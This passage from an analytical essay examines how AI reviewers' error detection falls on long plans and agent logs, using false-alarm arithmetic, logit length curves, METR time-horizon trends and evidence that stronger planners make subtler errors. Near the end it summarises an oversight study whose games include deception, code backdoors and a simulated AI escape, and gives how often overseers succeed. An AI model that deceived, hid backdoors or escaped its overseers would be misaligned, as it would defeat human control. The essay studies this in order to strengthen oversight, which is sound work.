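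The procedure also rejected more proofs that the graders considered correct. GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate for these proofs fell from 92.3% to 85.7%. Some of the extra rejections were probably justified. Of the 20 that Huang and colleagues examined for this model, ten pointed to a critical error that the graders had overlooked, and only four were baseless. For the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were baseless. Letting any reviewer stop a step therefore makes sense only if that reviewer's objections are usually worth reading.

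False alarms add up quickly on a long plan. The next table uses the earlier plan with 60 errors, 12 of which no reviewer can detect. Each reviewer is assumed to also flag 5% of the 2,940 correct steps, independently of the other reviewers.

| Reviewers | Real errors flagged by at least one | Correct steps flagged by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 147 |
| 2 | 47.3 | 287 |
| 3 | 47.9 | 419 |
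| 5 | 48 | 665 |

The second reviewer finds about five more errors and adds 140 false alarms. The next three together find less than one more error and add almost 380 false alarms, which would take about 126 hours to investigate at 20 minutes each. Reviewers who tend to flag the same correct steps would create less work, but reviewers chosen to be very different from each other may also flag very different correct steps.

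A team could spend less time checking objections by asking each reviewer for evidence that another person or program can check quickly, such as two steps that conflict or a sum that doesn't add up. It could also save the strict rule for steps that nobody can undo. In the server plan, one objection should be enough to stop the team from erasing the old server, while a disagreement about the wording of the final note can wait.

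### Bringing in outside evidence

Reviewers miss some errors because nothing they read contains the information that would reveal them. Tools and outside evidence can help here, even if the tools are no more capable than the reviewers. A calculator doesn't tend to drop one piece from a long row, as a language model does, and a soil survey doesn't depend on what the planner assumed about the ground.

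*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) reports an experiment in which an outside verification result replaced the vote of one of seven AI judges. The panel became more accurate, but only when the vote was close enough for one judge to change the decision. In the main experiment, 199 of the panel's 569 errors were in votes that close. In the other 370, even a correct verification result would not have changed the decision.

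Because several reviewers can miss the same error, a test result shouldn't be treated as one more opinion. If a program shows that two deliveries need the same crane at the same time, seven reviewers who approved the schedule shouldn't be able to overrule it without explaining why the program is wrong. Outside checks make mistakes too, so someone still has to investigate, but the votes of reviewers who never saw the evidence are of little help in judging whether the check is correct.

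Looking for evidence can also take less work than adding reviewers. One reviewer who looked up TravelPlanner's pricing rule would have been more useful for checking the Fort Lauderdale budget than a hundred who only reread the log.

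## Whether stronger reviewers flatten the length curve or shift it

The fifth premise is that stronger reviewers change the length curve in a known way. AI reviewers keep improving on short tests. A forecast for long plans depends on how much of that improvement carries over, and researchers have little direct evidence on this. So far, changing how a reviewer reads seems to have helped more on long agent records than switching to a better model.

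### One formula, two kinds of improvement

Let *d* be the chance that a reviewer detects a given error in a plan of *n* steps. A simple length curve is:

logit(*d*) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*n*/10)

The logit of a probability *d* is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(*d*/(1 − *d*)). A 50% chance has odds of 1 to 1 and a logit of 0. An 80% chance has odds of 4 to 1 and a logit of about 1.4, and a 20% chance has a logit of about −1.4. Logits can take any value, so a straight line in logits never predicts a probability below 0% or above 100%.

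In this formula, *a* is the reviewer's logit at ten steps, and *b* is the amount the logit falls each time the plan doubles in length. Raising *a* shifts the curve, and lowering *b* flattens it.

Suppose a reviewer detects 80% of errors at ten steps and has a *b* of 0.5. A plan of 3,000 steps is about 8.2 doublings longer, so the logit falls by about 4.1 and detection drops to 6%. The table compares this reviewer with one whose *a* is higher by 1 and one whose *b* is half as large.

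| Steps | Original reviewer | Shifted (*a* + 1) | Flattened (*b* halved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 92% | 80% |
| 50 | 56% | 77% | 69% |
| 150 | 36% | 61% | 60% |
| 500 | 19% | 39% | 49% |
| 3,000 | 6% | 15% | 34% |

The shifted reviewer looks clearly better than the original on a ten-step test, and the flattened one looks no better. The flattened reviewer finds more than twice as many errors as the shifted one on the 3,000-step plan. The two are equally good at 160 steps, which is about the length of an average LongRCA log and far longer than most solutions in mathematics tests.

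The shifted reviewer reaches each detection rate at four times the original length, so it detects 80% of errors at 40 steps instead of ten. With flattening, the multiple varies with the detection rate. The flattened reviewer still drops below 80% after ten steps, but below 50% only after 467 steps instead of 68. The ratio between the 50% length and the 80% length depends only on *b*, so researchers can use it to tell the two kinds of improvement apart.

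All of this assumes the second premise, that the logit keeps falling at the same rate. Real curves may bend, as in LongRCA, where the best method's accuracy levelled off after the shortest group of logs.

### How the scale can change the verdict

The same results can look like a shift on one scale and a flattening on another. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents completed research tasks without human help. The agents did the tasks and didn't review them, but the same arithmetic applies to review.

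| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 | Gain in percentage points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 23 | 1.05 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 22 | 1.28 |

Shorter and longer tasks gained almost equally in percentage points, but longer tasks gained more in logits, so the curve became flatter on that scale, with *b* falling from about 0.7 to 0.5. On the scale that makes a Weibull curve straight, the change is close to a pure shift. The agents may have had different tasks in October than in March, which would affect the comparison on every scale.

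Percentage points are enough to estimate how many errors will remain in plans of a tested length. A forecast for much longer plans needs a scale on which the length curve is straight, and data from short plans can't show which scale that is.

Slopes are hard to measure on any scale when scores are near 100%. Suppose two reviewers both detect 99% of errors at ten steps, but one has a *b* of 0.5 and the other a *b* of 1. At 20 steps, they would detect 98.4% and 97.3%, and researchers would need to test each reviewer on about 3,100 errors at that length to have an 80% chance of telling them apart. At 3,000 steps, the first would detect 62% of errors and the second 3%. As models approach perfect scores on short tests, those tests will become even less useful for predicting how well they review long plans, unless researchers choose errors that are harder to find.

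### Better models on long logs

Qi and colleagues gave the same failure logs to seven models, so we can compare the models at different log lengths. Each score is the share of logs in which the model identified the exact step where the decisive error occurred.

| Model | Who&When, 9 steps | Customer service, 29 steps | Household tasks, 60 steps | Software, 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 53% | 19% | 17% |
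| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 45% | 10% | 17% |
| GLM-5.1 | 43% | 47% | 15% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42% | 48% | 15% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | 42% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 43% | 13% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29% | 42% | 11% | 10% |

All seven models did far worse on the two sets of longer logs. Claude Opus 4.6 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model from the same company, by 17 percentage points on the shortest logs, but it led by only two points on the software logs and trailed by three on the household logs. Its advantage mostly disappeared on the longer logs, which fits neither a shift nor a flattening of the length curve.

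A flatter curve is an improvement only if it doesn't start much lower. Sonnet has the flattest curve in the table between nine and 120 steps, but only because it did poorly on the shortest logs. The process reward models in DeltaBench also had flat curves because their scores were low at every length.

GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-235B were almost equal on the shortest logs, but Qwen was more than twice as accurate on the software logs. This gap is weak evidence of a difference in slope because it comes from only nine of the 86 software logs, and GLM did better on the household logs. These results don't show that any of the seven models has a reliably flatter curve than the others.

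Zhang and colleagues, who built LongRCA, ran six procedures with five models on LongRCA-Mini, a subset of 200 logs with 40 from each of LongRCA's five sources. The table shows exact-step accuracy for three of the procedures.

| Model | Whole log at once | ECHO | RCTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3.5% | 10.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.5% | 13.0% | 27.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.0% | 20.5% | 31.5% |
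| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.5% | 18.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |

When the model read the whole log at once, replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-5.6 Sol raised accuracy from 7.5% to 17%. Using RCTA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead raised accuracy from 7.5% to 27%. With RCTA, the four strongest models were within five percentage points of each other.

Even with RCTA, the small Qwen model did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol did by simply reading the log, so a good procedure doesn't make up for every weakness in a model. Zhang and colleagues also didn't give every procedure the same computing budget, so some of RCTA's advantage may come from using more computation. Because they didn't publish these scores by length, we can't tell whether the better models shifted the curve or flattened it.

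### Ways of reading that might flatten the curve

For procedures, unlike models, there are results by length. Zhang and colleagues ran all six on the full set of 1,140 logs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Logs | Average steps | Whole log at once | RCTA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service tasks | 55 | 19.4% | 25.0% | 6 points |
| Web tasks | 59 | 16.9% | 33.3% | 16 points |
| Travel planning | 166 | 4.5% | 18.8% | 14 points |
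| Terminal tasks | 272 | 7.1% | 26.2% | 19 points |
| Software | 287 | 1.6% | 38.3% | 37 points |

RCTA's advantage over a single reading was generally larger on longer logs. The odds of naming the right step were about twice as high with RCTA in the shortest group of logs and about 16 times as high in the longest. This is the best available evidence that changing the reviewer can flatten the length curve, although the 16-fold figure is imprecise because a single reading named the right step in only about four of the 212 longest logs.

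Task type could still explain much of the pattern. In LongRCA-Mini, only the software and terminal logs explicitly record the instructions between agents that seem to help RCTA, so those instructions probably don't explain RCTA's gain on travel planning, where accuracy rose about fourfold.

Reading a log in parts isn't enough by itself to stop accuracy from falling as logs get longer. One of the six procedures went through each log step by step, and its accuracy fell from 13.4% in the shortest group to 0.5% in the longest. Another repeatedly halved the log to locate the error, and its accuracy fell from 7.2% to 1.4%. Both did worse than a single reading in the shortest group, and neither was clearly better in the longest.

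Retrieving the original evidence, as RCTA does for the steps it flags as suspicious, looks more promising. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the chosen passages and their summaries with evenly spaced excerpts, accuracy on LongRCA-Mini fell from 28% to 22%, a difference that could be due to chance. The chosen passages also improved the odds that the model's input included the decisive step by more than they improved its final answers, so finding the relevant text is evidently not enough to produce a correct answer.

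Qi and colleagues' system, TrajDebug, also keeps the original text of important steps. It identified the decisive error in over 20% of the longest logs, compared with about 14% for the best rival method. It beat the same model reading the log directly by six percentage points on the nine-step logs, 17 on the household logs and seven on the software logs. These gains suggest some flattening of the length curve, but most of it comes from the household tasks.

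**Explicitly recording the state** has worked for artificial plans of different lengths. When Sarrof and colleagues rewrote the Lights Out puzzle so that each action stated which lights were on, small models checked plans of up to 200 actions almost perfectly. Nobody appears to have run a similar test on plans in ordinary language.

Letting a reviewer run tools can remove the effect of length on how well it detects some errors, such as wrong totals. But the reviewer still has to notice which checks are needed and supply the right inputs, which it might do less well on a long plan. No published study appears to compare reviewers with and without tools on the same work at several lengths.

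Another approach is to send the cases a weaker reviewer is unsure about to a stronger one. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for this. The weaker reviewer scores each step, and the algorithm accepts steps with high scores, rejects those with low scores and sends the rest to the stronger reviewer, such as a human expert. It also sends a few randomly chosen steps with high or low scores, and adjusts its two thresholds when the weaker reviewer turns out to be wrong.

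The user sets limits on the miss rate and the false alarm rate, and Kiyani and colleagues prove that the algorithm stays within them, apart from a small allowance, however many steps it processes. The proof doesn't assume that the cheap reviewer is accurate. If that reviewer got worse late in a long plan, the algorithm would send more steps to the expert to keep the miss rate within its limit. Tests on mathematics problems and step-by-step puzzles support the method.

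The guarantee assumes the strong reviewer is always right, which isn't realistic for most plans. It also limits the share of errors missed, not their number, so with a limit of 10%, six of the 60 errors in the 3,000-step plan could remain.

### What task lengths suggest

There is far more data on how long a task AI agents can complete. Kwa and colleagues fitted METR's data with the same kind of curve as the formula above, but measured task length by the time a person needs instead of the number of steps. They fitted a separate slope for each agent, so a change in the ratio between the 50% and 80% time horizons would show whether newer agents have flatter curves.

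Across models released from 2019 to early 2025, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days, a difference well within the margin of error. At those rates, the 50% horizon would grow about 1,500-fold in six years, while the ratio would shrink by only about a tenth. On this evidence, progress in doing tasks over that period shifted the length curve and barely flattened it.

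Some later models fit that pattern less well. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *b* between 0.5 and 0.7. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first estimated the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. The ratio is almost 11, which gives a *b* of about 0.4. Opus 4.5 was no better than older models on the 80% measure, and its progress was mostly on longer tasks.

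A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that models' slopes had been approaching people's flatter slope and roughly reached it with Opus 4.5. The participant calls the trend noisy and notes that it was not statistically significant across companies until that model came out.

METR's more recent figures don't resolve the question. Its January 2026 revision put the doubling time of the 50% horizon at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates with new measurements, describes the trends at 50% and 80% as very similar. But METR cautioned in January 2026 that the two horizons aren't fully independent estimates, because both come from a curve with only two parameters.

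The estimates are also becoming less certain as agents complete most of the available tasks. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of five to 66 hours. A METR analysis from March 2026 reports that fixing one mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. The post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the published 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities had become harder to measure.

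Real work may follow a different curve from METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary on OpenAI's internal data, argues that the 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The curve became flatter if the 50% horizon kept pace with that trend; otherwise, progress on real work was just slower.

Even an accurate slope is ambiguous, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks also flattens the curve. METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a reviewer's length curve were flat for the same reason, the reviewer's average score would be a poor predictor of how well it reviews a particular plan.

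### Small gains on each step

Sinha and colleagues explain why a small gain on a short test can matter a great deal for long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is *p*ⁿ. That chance falls to *s* when *n* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*).

| Accuracy per step | 80% chance of no mistakes | 50% chance of no mistakes |
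|---|---|---|
| 99% | 22 steps | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 223 steps | 693 steps |

Raising accuracy by less than one percentage point makes both lengths ten times as long. The ratio between them stays at 3.1, so the curve shifts without flattening. The same calculation applies to false alarms. If a reviewer wrongly flagged 0.1% of correct steps instead of 1%, error-free plans ten times as long would pass equally often.

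In the running-total experiment, though, accuracy didn't stay constant. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns.

Sinha and colleagues traced the decline to two causes, the growing amount of text and the influence of earlier mistakes. When the history contained no mistakes, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, while smaller ones had become less accurate, so greater size flattened the decline caused by more text. Size didn't reduce the influence of earlier mistakes, but reasoning did, and so did removing the earlier turns for models that don't reason.

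Reasoning also let models add far more numbers in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 managed only a handful without reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100. GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Majority voting over several attempts helped only slightly.

These results make it plausible that better models will also have flatter length curves when they review plans, especially if they judge each section without seeing their earlier verdicts. But the models in this experiment had a complete plan and all the information they needed. Adding up 2,000 numbers doesn't require a model to work out which steps rest on a bad assumption, as reviewing a plan does.

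### When the planner improves too

So far the errors have stayed the same while the reviewer improved. In practice, the models that write plans will also improve, and their remaining errors may be harder to find.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of problem difficulty, the strength of the model that wrote the solution and the strength of the reviewer. They had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each judge solutions by all 15. Difficulty mainly affected whether reviewers accepted correct solutions, while the writer's strength mainly affected whether they rejected wrong ones. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

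Weak writers often contradicted themselves or made other surface errors. Strong writers tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. When Zhou and colleagues had another model look for surface errors, it found fewer in solutions by stronger writers.

A drop from 68% to 17% is about 2.3 logits, more than twice the improvement of the shifted reviewer in the first example. If the errors were harder by the same amount, that reviewer's detection rate at ten steps would fall from 92% to 51%, well below its 80% before the improvement.

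The plans could still get better, because a stronger planner makes fewer errors. Suppose the planner's errors in 3,000 steps fall from 60 to 15 while the reviewer's miss rate rises from 32% to 83%, as Qwen2.5-72B's did. The errors left after review would fall from about 19 to 12, a drop of only about 35%, even though the planner made 75% fewer errors. With these miss rates, the planner would have to cut its errors by more than 61% for the reviewed plan to improve.

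Using a stronger reviewer doesn't always make review reliable. On mathematics problems of medium difficulty, the better reviewers were at solving the problems, the more accurately they judged solutions. On hard problems, their accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o's advantage over the small Qwen2.5-7B also shrank when the solutions came from strong writers, because both reviewers missed most of the errors.

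Those models are old, and newer ones do better. In the physics study, Fable 5 caught 73% of the flawed solutions that frontier models had written. Some of the effect may also come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make up a larger share of a strong writer's apparent errors.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models a contest in which an overseer tries to stop a stronger AI system from deceiving it. It gives both sides Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to predict results. A 400-point lead gives the overseer odds of 10 to 1 in its favour, so the difference in ratings is a rescaled logit. The overseer's chance of winning improves only if its rating rises by more than its opponent's.

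In four games, Engels and colleagues measured how much each side's rating rose with the general ability of the model playing it. They then estimated the chance of successful oversight when the stronger system was 400 points ahead in general ability, allowing for a chain of intermediate overseers.

| Game | Which side gained more from general ability | Successful oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a debate | The judge | 51.7% |
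| Finding the hidden player in Mafia | The players searching | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | The model inserting it | 10.0% |
| Stopping a simulated AI escape | The monitor | 9.4% |

In the escape game, the monitor gained more from general ability than its opponent did but still usually lost, so where each side starts matters as well as how fast it improves. In the backdoor game, stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but overseers were no worse at spotting the working ones, which complicates the idea that stronger models make subtler errors.

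An ordinary planner isn't trying to hide its errors, so these percentages don't apply directly to plan review. But they do show that knowing the reviewer improved isn't enough to predict the result, which also depends on how the errors change.

Neither study varied the length of the work, so we don't know whether a stronger planner would only lower the length curve or also make it steeper. Zhou and colleagues' explanation gives some reason to expect both. A reviewer can catch a contradiction by comparing two nearby lines. But if every later step is consistent with an early wrong assumption, the reviewer may have to go back to a document from hundreds of steps before to catch it, as with the nightly price in the Fort Lauderdale trip. Researchers could test this by having the same reviewers check plans by weaker and stronger planners at several lengths, with experts marking the errors.
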